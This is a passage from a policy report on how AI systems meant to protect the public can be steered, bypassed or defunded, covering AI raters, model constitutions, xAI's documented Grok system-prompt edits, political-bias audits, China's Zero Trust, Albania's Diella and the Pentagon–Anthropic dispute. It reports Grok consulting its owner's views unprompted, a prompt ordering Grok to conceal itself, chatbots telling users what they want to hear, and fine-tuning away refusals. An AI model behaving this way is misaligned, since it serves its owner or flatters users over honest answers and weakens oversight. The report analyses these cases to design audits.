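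Google could leave because it had other suppliers and money to spend. A finance ministry tied to one developer for five years might be unable to leave if a construction group bought the company that supplied the developer's raters. The developer could check for tampering by sending the same 1,000 pairs of findings to two suppliers. If raters at one chose suspension 60% of the time and raters at the other 50%, the difference would be more than four times its standard error, which chance would be unlikely to produce. But if both suppliers worked from the same slanted guidelines, their raters would agree and the developer would not detect the slant.

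### When a model does the rating

A developer can avoid human suppliers of preference data by having a language model compare each pair of answers against a written specification and choose the better one. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to rank responses and to produce artificial training data. Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's lead authors, considers this use in training more important than giving the model the text as instructions. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, says the document may be better understood as a guide to raising the model than as a law for it to follow.

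This moves power from raters to the people who write the rules. With 40 human raters, someone who wanted to bring support for suspension down to 45% might have to replace ten of them or persuade many to follow a new guideline. With an AI rater, a rule writer can change one sentence and have the software repeat every comparison overnight. Human raters can also misapply an instruction they dislike or talk to a journalist, as xAI's tutors did, while an AI rater is unlikely to do either.

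AI raters are easier for outsiders to audit than human raters, though. If the developer hands over the specification, the rating model and the pairs of answers, the administrative court can repeat the ratings with and without the disputed sentence. It could never do this with human raters, who forget and leave. The court would need the text the developer actually used, which companies don't always publish promptly. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values in late 2025. Amanda Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training, and the company published the full constitution in January 2026.

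The author's control is also incomplete, because written rules leave room for interpretation. OpenAI built a model to rank answers by its Model Spec and found that the results could depend on which model it used. The model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. An old bias in human ratings can therefore survive in an AI rater after the rules change, and whoever picks the rating model shares power with whoever writes the rules.

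### Who writes and approves the rules

Anthropic and OpenAI organize the writing differently, as the following comparison shows.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Two lead authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and other staff; Claude models supplied some first drafts | Dozens of staff have contributed text |
| Outside comment | 17 named people gave detailed feedback or discussed it | Feedback forms, published criticism and surveys |
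| Final authority | The company's official decision-making processes | A broad group of staff from several departments |
| Revision | Anthropic expects important changes | Four updates logged between September 2025 and August 2026 |

The outsiders whom Anthropic thanks include a Catholic bishop, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, and Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, who helped write Forethought's analysis of AI-enabled coups. Their influence may explain some of the constitution's emphasis on hidden loyalties and seizures of power, though Carlsmith drafted much of the section on concentrated power. The outsiders could advise but could not block a change.

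A small group of authors can write a more consistent document, and readers know whom to question about it. OpenAI's larger group makes it harder for one person to add a sentence unnoticed, and OpenAI says that real agreement is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely. But its reviewers all answer to the same leadership, so having more of them would offer less protection if that leadership wanted a particular result.

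OpenAI's rules are also ranked by authority, which can make the highest ones look more permanent than they are. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, pointed out that whoever holds the top level can change the other rules. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed the top level "Root" and placed it above system messages to make clear which rules nobody can override in a conversation. The Root level protects those rules from a ministry that writes a system prompt, but not from OpenAI, which can publish a new edition.

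The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* argues that Claude's constitution is in practice a tool for shaping a model, and that it neither binds Anthropic nor creates legal liability. It also notes that no internationally approved equivalent based on human rights exists. This matters more for the contract reviewer, which suppliers can't avoid, than for a chatbot, whose customers can choose another. For the reviewer, parliament could write the most important definitions into the Act and leave the developer to explain them to the model.

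### Asking the public

Both companies have consulted people outside the industry. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it. In tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and performed about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for its commercial models, but it later took a principle about disability rights from it.

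OpenAI ran pilot studies of a similar size, then recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries for a larger effort, *Collective alignment* (2025). About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good reply. OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of its rule-reading model.

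Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. OpenAI probably counted agreement on pairs of answers, in which case even random rankings would agree half the time. Agreement was strong on honesty and fairness but weaker on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model drafted changes and tested which ones would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. The automated method could handle many more responses, but it missed things the researcher noticed, such as participants' wish for the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent.

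Staff then adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Proposals to change the highest-ranking rules were the least likely to succeed. In its September 2025 release notes, OpenAI credited the exercise with several improvements but did not list them all. The study compared people's preferences with a document. It did not test whether a model trained on the revised document behaved differently, so it offers less evidence of an effect on a model than the 2023 experiment does.

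OpenAI had good reasons to keep some control, since participants judged individual answers and could not see, for example, whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. But the company also chose the prompts, wrote or generated the answers and interpreted the results, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. As in the example with suspension, the note and approval, the choice of comparisons can change what the group appears to want. OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits and released the data, so outsiders can at least check how it interpreted the responses.

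Anthropic has since taken a more conversational approach. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In a discussion, participants can raise objections that a ranking exercise has no room for. But discussions produce no count that outsiders could compare with the next edition of the rules, which makes it easier for a company to listen without changing anything.

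A public panel on the contract reviewer would have more power if parliament let it choose some of the cases and vote on the final wording. The earlier proposal to exempt urgent contracts shows why the choice of cases matters. Panel members who saw only a case about a delayed shipment of medicine would probably support the exemption. They might decide differently if they also saw some of the unlawful contracts it would let through.

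## Observed changes to deployed chatbots by owners and governments

A public panel could vote on the exact wording of the contract reviewer's rules, and the finance ministry could change that wording the next day by adding a sentence to the system prompt. The best public records of operators making such edits come from chatbots. Chatbots are not protective AIs, because no law gives them a public task, but these records show how quickly an owner can change a deployed model, whom the owner blames when a change goes wrong, and how much outsiders can find out.

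### Three changes to Grok in 2025

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers posts in public on Elon Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the discovery to a user called Wyatt Walls, who posted screenshots. According to Fortune (2025), the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had acted without asking anyone, had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line after users complained. It's unclear how long it had been there.

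xAI claimed credit for leaving its prompts open to inspection. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) points out that the same prompt told Grok not to display it. Babuschkin said this was only to keep the text from slipping into answers by accident.

Early on 14 May, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI called this an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company did not reveal who had made the change or how. Grok produced what it claimed was the instruction, but a chatbot's account of its own prompt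 is poor evidence.

xAI did admit that the person had got around its review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the remedies it promised: publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, adding checks so that no employee could edit them without review, and having staff watch for bad answers around the clock.

The July episode tested those remedies within two months. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated the published prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. By 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

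xAI blamed a set of discarded instructions for Grok's behaviour, not the new "politically incorrect" line that had seemed the obvious cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports the company's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored these instructions. They ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI said it had run ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which part causes a problem. Its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, traced the behaviour to three lines. They told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. When a thread was full of hate speech, these lines led Grok to post hate speech too.

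This time xAI blamed an update rather than an employee. It deleted the old code, reorganized the system and published the new prompt. It also removed the "politically incorrect" line on 9 July and added a similar one on 12 July, according to the edit history that Neumann and colleagues reproduce. That sequence fits xAI's account that the line was not the main cause, but it also suggests that the company wanted such a line despite the scandal.

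### A loyalty without an instruction

That same month, users found that Grok 4, a new version, sometimes looked up its owner's opinions before giving its own. When one user asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it read Musk's posts on the subject before answering, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. In AFP's own tests, Grok cited Musk on only some questions. It denied having instructions to consult him.

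The denial may have been accurate. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, identified xAI as its developer, and searched for what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them. On 15 July, xAI added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

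If xAI's explanation is right, nobody had to instruct the chatbot to agree with Elon Musk, and its behavior resembles what So and Imas found when they told models whom the models reported to. An AI contract reviewer that could identify the finance ministry as its operator might likewise search for the minister's speeches before judging a bridge contract. The administrative court could detect this if the servers logged every search.

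### What the edits did to Grok's answers

The New York Times measured how the edits affected Grok's answers to a wider range of questions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, under the prompts that xAI had used at different dates. This method separates the effect of the instructions from the effect of retraining, though the answers may differ from those that users got at the time.

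One question put to Grok was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to choose without neutral statistics. In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" on this subject and promised to fix it. Under the prompt of 6 July, Grok answered that data linked the left to more violent incidents.

By 11 July, the edits had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Editing a short prompt therefore changed the answers quickly but imprecisely. xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. Its answers were more neutral,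 much like those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is good evidence that the slant came from the prompt.

A later comparison, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), found a change between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 that an average would have hidden. Scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The study tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, with 50 conversations for each of five political identities. Another model scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

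| | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to strongly liberal users | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7, depending on the turn |
| Answers to moderately conservative users | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Answers to strongly conservative users | 0 (only two answers) | 0.8 |
| All users, counting each refusal as 5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Grok 3 gave both liberals and conservatives roughly the answers they wanted to hear. Grok 4.3 stopped doing this for liberals but still did it for conservatives, and it answered conservatives more often than Grok 3 had. The overall average hardly moved because both versions refused to answer most of the time. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change or caused it by accident. He could compare the two versions only because he had saved the February conversations with Grok 3, which is no longer available.

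An average could hide the same kind of change in the contract reviewer. Suppose it suspends 20% of contracts from cities run by the government's party and 20% from cities run by the opposition. After an update, it suspends 10% from the government's cities and 30% from the opposition's. If the two groups sign equal numbers of contracts, the overall rate is still 20%, and a ministry that published only that rate could truthfully report no change.

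### Models built under Chinese content rules

Governments can influence a model without owning it or editing its prompt. China's interim rules for generative AI, in effect since 15 August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A developer can comply by filtering the training text, training the model to refuse, or blocking answers before they reach the user, who may not be able to tell these methods apart.

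Timoneda's audit of six developers' systems included one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Refusals made up 76% of the DeepSeek system's answers on abortion, about the same as for the French company Mistral's system (78%) and less than for Grok (85%). On climate change, it kept to the scientific consensus regardless of who was asking. It also readily discussed Catalan independence, and generally moved toward the user's position.

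None of these subjects is especially sensitive in China, so the results don't rule out state influence on DeepSeek's system, but they are useful as a baseline. If a model discusses independence for Catalonia but refuses to discuss independence for Taiwan, the refusal can't be explained by a general reluctance to discuss separatism. Timoneda used a similar comparison when he asked all six systems about pineapple on pizza. All six adapted to the user's taste, which showed that their restraint on politics was not due to an inability to adapt.

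Deliberate training is harder to distinguish from skewed source data. A model trained mostly on censored accounts of an event may repeat them, so a false answer doesn't show that the developer deliberately trained the model to give it. A refusal is stronger evidence of deliberate training, especially if the model answers the same question in another language. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. The chatbot could evidently answer questions about Putin, but the gap alone doesn't show whether Google chose it. Such a gap also doesn't prove that a chatbot's home government controls it, since Google is an American company.

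When a developer releases a model's weights, as DeepSeek has, an auditor can also run the model on another computer. If it answers there but refuses on the company's website, the company is probably filtering the service. If it refuses in both places, the auditor can fine-tune a copy to stop refusing, which was easy in the TamperBench experiments. Accurate answers from that copy would mean the model had the knowledge all along and later training had suppressed it.

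### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

The United States has tried to influence models through purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to be kept out of the models. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications and evaluations without handing over the weights. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking the terms may have to pay for removing its system. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts.

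The order doesn't regulate how companies build models for other customers. But maintaining two versions is expensive, so a company that wants federal business may change the version everyone uses.

There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Officials who use a chatbot to draft letters or summarize evidence should not have to accept its owner's politics. If a vendor quietly added an instruction like the one that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism, a neutrality clause would give the agency grounds to cancel the contract. The disclosure terms could also reveal instructions that most companies keep secret.

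The main objection is that the buyer decides what counts as neutral. An order whose examples of dogma all come from one side encourages vendors to worry only about offending the other side. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has since shown that a government may use its buying power against the limits a vendor sets on its model. The danger is greater for a contract reviewer, because a ministry that could end the contract over "bias" could call any unwelcome finding biased.

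Neutrality is also hard to measure. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that the left-leaning answers in standard tests depend partly on who the model infers is asking. When the test identified the asker as conservative, the lean disappeared and in several cases reversed. Identifying the asker as progressive changed almost nothing, as if the models had already assumed a progressive asker. An agency and a vendor could therefore test the same model honestly and disagree about its politics.

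A contract could narrow the argument by specifying the test. Timoneda recommends reporting, for each topic, what share of users get an answer, whether that share depends on their politics, whether the chatbot's position depends on their politics, and what a refusal conveys. Agreed thresholds for the first three would give whoever runs the agency less discretion. Someone would still have to choose the topics and decide which questions have a correct answer.

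### Publishing the prompt

Disclosing system prompts is a more modest remedy than judging their politics, and chatbot users seem to want it. Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts from company documents and public code repositories and sorted their contents into seven topics. They then showed examples to 109 English speakers in an online survey. All but 12% had known or suspected that system prompts existed. When participants divided 100 points among ten possible risks, biased worldviews received the most.

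Most participants (89%) wanted some disclosure of the prompt, though about a quarter of these wanted it only in certain situations, such as when a chatbot gives legal or medical advice. Many wanted to see the prompt when they first used a system (60%) or after an update (55%). Most (73%) accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks. Most also wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% asked for unrestricted editing.

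The survey's sample was small, and 44% of respondents used AI at least daily. The survey also recorded what people said they wanted rather than what they would do. Few customers are likely to read hundreds of lines of instructions after each update. Publishing the instructions could still help customers if journalists and researchers read them, as the Times did when it ran Grok's old prompts.

Neumann and colleagues propose logging what changed in each prompt, when, why and on whose authority. Such a log would have helped anyone investigating xAI's two employees. But it would have to cover everything that reaches the model. In July, xAI blamed instructions that came through a separate piece of code, so an outsider comparing versions of the main prompt could easily have blamed the wrong line. For the contract reviewer, the servers should record the complete text the model receives for each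 decision and send a copy to the administrative court.

A published prompt also doesn't show whether or how a model has been retrained, and models don't always follow their prompts, so outsiders need to test a model's behaviour as well as read its prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) offers a method for detecting ideological changes from a model's answers alone. The method appeared to work when the researchers compared Grok 4's long published prompt with a version they had biased toward a conservative Christian worldview. This was a single change that they had made themselves, so it's uncertain how well the method would detect a smaller change that someone was trying to hide.

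### The changes that nobody notices

Each of the three changes to Grok became public because it was crude. The February line named Musk and Trump, the May bot brought up South Africa in conversations about other things, and the July bot praised Hitler. Counting such scandals can't tell us how often owners make subtler changes. Suppose companies make 10 crude changes and 90 subtle ones, and outsiders notice 9 of the crude ones and 3 of the subtle ones. The public record would contain 12 changes, three quarters of them crude. It would be the same if companies had made 900 subtle changes and outsiders had still noticed only 3.

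*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports three changes in chatbot services that an ordinary user could miss because they left little or no trace on the screen. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 possible reforms.

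Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. It judged that an action had no material effect in 8% of cases at one setting and 14% at another, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. Anthropic published no new version of the system prompt in that period, and Vasilyev could not find the cause. Another change came when Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new service. The chatbot's average confidence fell from about 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, and the most visible sign was a renamed menu option.

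Routine engineering could explain all of this, and none of it is evidence of political steering. But a deliberate change of the same size would have been just as hard to see. Vasilyev noticed only because he had asked the same questions every day and kept the answers.

Fewer people would notice by chance if the contract reviewer changed than if Grok did, because anyone on X can read Grok's replies. A supplier that wrongly escapes suspension has no reason to complain, and a losing bidder may never see the file. To detect changes, the administrative court could have the reviewer judge the same 200 old contracts every day and investigate any lasting shift in its findings. The court would need to keep the set secret and replace part of it regularly, because if the ministry learned which contracts were in the test, it could leave the findings on those contracts alone and change the findings on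 others.

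## Cases in which a protective system was replaced, switched off or defunded

The administrative court's daily test can show that the contract reviewer still judges 200 old contracts as it did when parliament approved it. The reviewer would pass this test even if the ministry had stopped sending it new contracts. Locking the weights and instructions keeps people from changing the reviewer, but the reviewer still depends on other people for money, records, servers and a court that acts on its findings.

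### Ways to neutralize an unchanged reviewer

An opponent who can't alter the reviewer has at least six other options.

| Form | What happens in the example | Why outsiders may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The ministry buys another system and gives it the reviewer's job | The new system can keep the old name |
| Forking | The ministry fine-tunes a copy of the reviewer and uses the copy instead | Most of the copy's findings match the original's |
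| Loss of funds | The ministry pays for too little computing to read every contract | The reviewer still publishes findings |
| Loss of data access | The registrar stops supplying ownership records | A contract with a hidden owner looks clean |
| Vacancy | Nobody appoints judges to the court that examines suspended contracts | The reviewer goes on suspending contracts, and the suspensions lapse after thirty days |
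| Loss of legal force | Parliament turns suspension into advice | The findings read as they did before |

Any of these can happen innocently. A ministry may replace an outdated system with a better one, and a judge's seat may stay empty because the parties can't agree on a candidate. Replacing the reviewer requires a purchase and amending the Act requires a vote, but a vacancy or a lapsed budget can result from inaction alone, which leaves no order for a journalist to find or a court to overturn.

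### China's Zero Trust

The closest reported case of officials switching off an AI anti-corruption system comes from China. In *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, a South China Morning Post article that The Star reprinted in February 2019, Stephen Chen described a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had built with the Communist Party's internal discipline bodies. It could draw on more than 150 protected government databases, which it used to map officials' relatives and friends and look for warning signs, such as a jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a public contract in a relative's name. It then estimated the chance that corruption explained them and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set threshold, but people made the final decisions.

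Only 30 counties and cities took part, covering about 1% of the country's area. They were relatively poor and far from the centres of power, and one researcher said this was to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats. Even so, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, shut the system down, according to the researchers. An official in Ningxiang, also in Hunan, said his agency was one of the few still using it and was "under enormous pressure". In Xiushui, in Jiangxi province, a discipline official said that nobody in government had wanted to hand over data, but that they usually did "with a bit of pressure".

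The headline of Chen's article suggests that the counties dropped Zero Trust because it worked too well. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Most of the people he quotes are anonymous, and none of the local authorities answered his questions. One researcher came closest to stating a motive, saying that the local governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology".

The number of officials caught doesn't settle the question either. Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Over the same period, the authorities disciplined more than 1.4 million people nationwide. The pilot areas covered about 1% of the territory and accounted for about 0.6% of the cases. That could be more than their share, since remote areas tend to have fewer officials, but it isn't clearly more than human inspectors would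 have found.

Local leaders also had reasonable objections. The system gave poor explanations of how it reached its conclusions, and it monitored the private lives of officials and their families. Some officials pointed out that no law or regulation authorized a computer to read sensitive databases. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require evidence of what the county leaders intended, such as minutes of the meetings where they decided to drop the system.

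The dispute over data matters especially for the contract reviewer, because a registrar who wants to protect a supplier will find it easier to cite privacy law than to admit the real reason for withholding records. Parliament could remove that excuse by listing in the Act the records the reviewer may read. It could also require the reviewer to suspend any contract whose owner it can't identify, so that withholding records would delay the supplier's contract instead of helping it through.

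It is unclear whether Zero Trust still runs anywhere, but the Chinese authorities still support using AI to detect corruption. Yang (2026) reports in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* that the party's top discipline body has backed wider use of AI and big data. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes a case in Zhejiang province, where investigators detained an administrator of state assets in January 2025 after an AI system flagged several tenders. They found that he had taken bribes from bidders to pay off members of tender review committees. The story comes from a state television series about corrupt officials, and its producers had good reason to choose a successful case.

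The party leadership backs the newer systems. County officials could abandon a small pilot, but they would find it much harder to refuse a national programme that monitors them. That backing also lets the leadership decide who is exempt from monitoring.

### Albania's Diella

Diella, Albania's AI minister, has received far more publicity than Zero Trust but has so far played a much smaller part in catching anyone. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) launched it in January 2025 as a chatbot to help citizens use online public services. That September, presidential decrees made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of that name. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* quotes Rama promising that tenders would be "100% free of corruption" and saying that he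 was not delegating final decisions to the software. In a speech to parliament, the avatar said it had no relatives to favour and described its loyalty as mathematical.

The people in charge of such a system can still have their own interests. In December 2025, an anti-corruption investigation led to house arrest for AKSHI's director and deputy director (Tirana Times, 2025). IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarizes later findings by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

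According to another summary of the OCCRP's work, *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, men in a vehicle with a police siren seized a technology entrepreneur in August 2025. He said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless his company withdrew its complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors suspect that the group behind the tender scheme organized the kidnapping.

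These are accusations, and nobody had been indicted by August 2026. Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reports that the High Court has since replaced the former director's house arrest with a travel ban and an order to report to the police twice a month. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports no sign that anyone misused the platform.

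Diella is therefore not an example of a captured AI, but its operator, AKSHI, has the same conflict of interest as the finance ministry in the example. AKSHI buys technology through the kind of tender that Diella is supposed to check. This conflict would remain even after an acquittal, though a conviction would make it more alarming.

The kidnapping allegation also supports automatic review. If a court hears about a rigged tender only when a losing bidder complains, a criminal group can protect the tender by frightening the bidder. Threatening the bidder achieves much less when the contract reviewer suspends suspicious contracts without waiting for a complaint, although the group might threaten an engineer or a judge instead.

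Diella can't yet do this. A year after its appointment, it had no staff or budget of its own, and its role in procurement was still being developed. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces a more recent video message in which the avatar claimed to have 20,000 exchanges a day with citizens and described transforming procurement as a future task.

Diella also has no legal power of its own. On 8 October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge that 39 opposition members of parliament had brought against the decrees. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which the court published a month later. The court considers Diella a tool for processing procurement data, without legal personality or the ability to act independently. It reasoned that using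 such a tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who holds the power remains responsible for anything done with it.

The court decided that the decrees concerned one person, the prime minister, and were not general rules it could review in this kind of case. It also found that the opposition members had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the court did not rule that the appointment was constitutional. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

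Under this reasoning, a minister cannot blame the computer for a bad decision, but a warning from Diella would also bind nobody unless a law obliged an official to act on it. The thirty-day suspension in the Public Contracts Act creates such an obligation, so removing it would do a lot of damage.

The court also wants people to be able to suspend an AI system when there is a risk that someone has manipulated it or compromised its data. A minister could falsely allege tampering, just as they could falsely allege capture, so parliament could give the administrative court the power to suspend the contract reviewer.

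### The Pentagon and a supplier that set limits

A developer can put limits into its contract with a government as well as into its model, but the government can then look for another developer. This happened in the United States in 2026. Anthropic had been supplying its Claude models to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

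On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them six months to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. This legal label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, and it can shut a company out of defence work. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics doubted that the wording did much more than restate existing law.

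The department argued that the law already governs surveillance and weapons, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. It also feared that a supplier with access to its own model might alter or disable the model at a critical moment. Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. It added that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of a person's life from data that agencies are allowed to buy.

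The department's argument about the veto has some merit, since voters can remove a government but have no say in a supplier's terms. The argument is weaker where the law is out of date, because "any lawful purpose" then permits uses that legislators never considered. A customer entitled to reject a supplier's terms can also do so without calling the supplier a security risk.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. As of April, the department could keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but other agencies could still use Claude.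 Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

Lin's order did not require the department to buy Claude. A court can stop a government from retaliating against a supplier, but will rarely stop it from choosing a more accommodating one. If the contract reviewer's developer refused to add an exemption for urgent contracts, the finance ministry could let the agreement expire and invite bids from companies willing to add it. Parliament could prevent this by writing the limit into the Act, so that it bound every supplier.

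### Human watchdogs whose mandates survived

Since January 2025, the US government has disabled or weakened several human watchdogs while leaving their official duties in place. The administration's defenders say an elected president should control the executive branch, including the people who audit it. Whether or not they are right, these cases show which parts of an institution an opponent can remove without changing its mandate.

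Inspectors general audit federal departments from the inside. On 24 January 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 of them by email, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. In September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued, because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later.

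A similar notice rule for the contract reviewer would have the same weakness. If the Act made the ministry wait thirty days before switching to a new system, the opposition would have a month to object, but the ministry could still switch afterwards. The rule would be stronger if the old reviewer had to keep working until the administrative court had tested its replacement on past contracts.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US counterterrorism programmes. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025, the White House dismissed its three Democratic members. One seat was already empty, so only one member remained. The board kept its staff and legal duties, but it could no longer open new investigations or issue reports as a board.

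An opponent of an AI reviewer would look for a vacancy in the administrative court that rules on its suspensions, because the reviewer doesn't retire or resign. In its first year, the reviewer suspended 600 contracts, or 50 a month, and the court struck down 150 of them. If five judges each decide ten of these cases a month and three retire without being replaced, the other two can decide only 20. The remaining 30 suspensions lapse each month, and about 90 unlawful contracts a year go ahead. If the law requires at least three judges for a decision, the court can't decide any cases, and all 150 unlawful contracts go ahead.

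The effect of an empty court depends on what happens when a suspension reaches its time limit without a ruling. If suspensions lasted until a judge ruled, an empty court would hold up every suspended contract, including the orders for medicine. The government would have a strong reason to fill the seats, but the delays would do patients some harm. Letting retired judges keep sitting until their successors arrive would avoid both problems.

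The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises banks and lenders, was designed to withstand pressure over its budget. Its money comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so Congress doesn't have to approve the funding each year. But the bureau's director has to request it. In February 2025, the acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work and said the bureau needed no new funds for the next quarter because its reserves were large enough.

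In July 2025, Congress cut the cap on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding requests from 12% to 6.5% of a figure based on the Federal Reserve's past expenses. In November, Justice Department lawyers argued that the Fed could not lawfully fund the bureau while the Fed was losing money. A judge rejected that argument in December, and Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, requested $145 million in January 2026. The bureau's founders had set up its funding to protect it from a hostile Congress, but they had not planned for a director who would not request the money.

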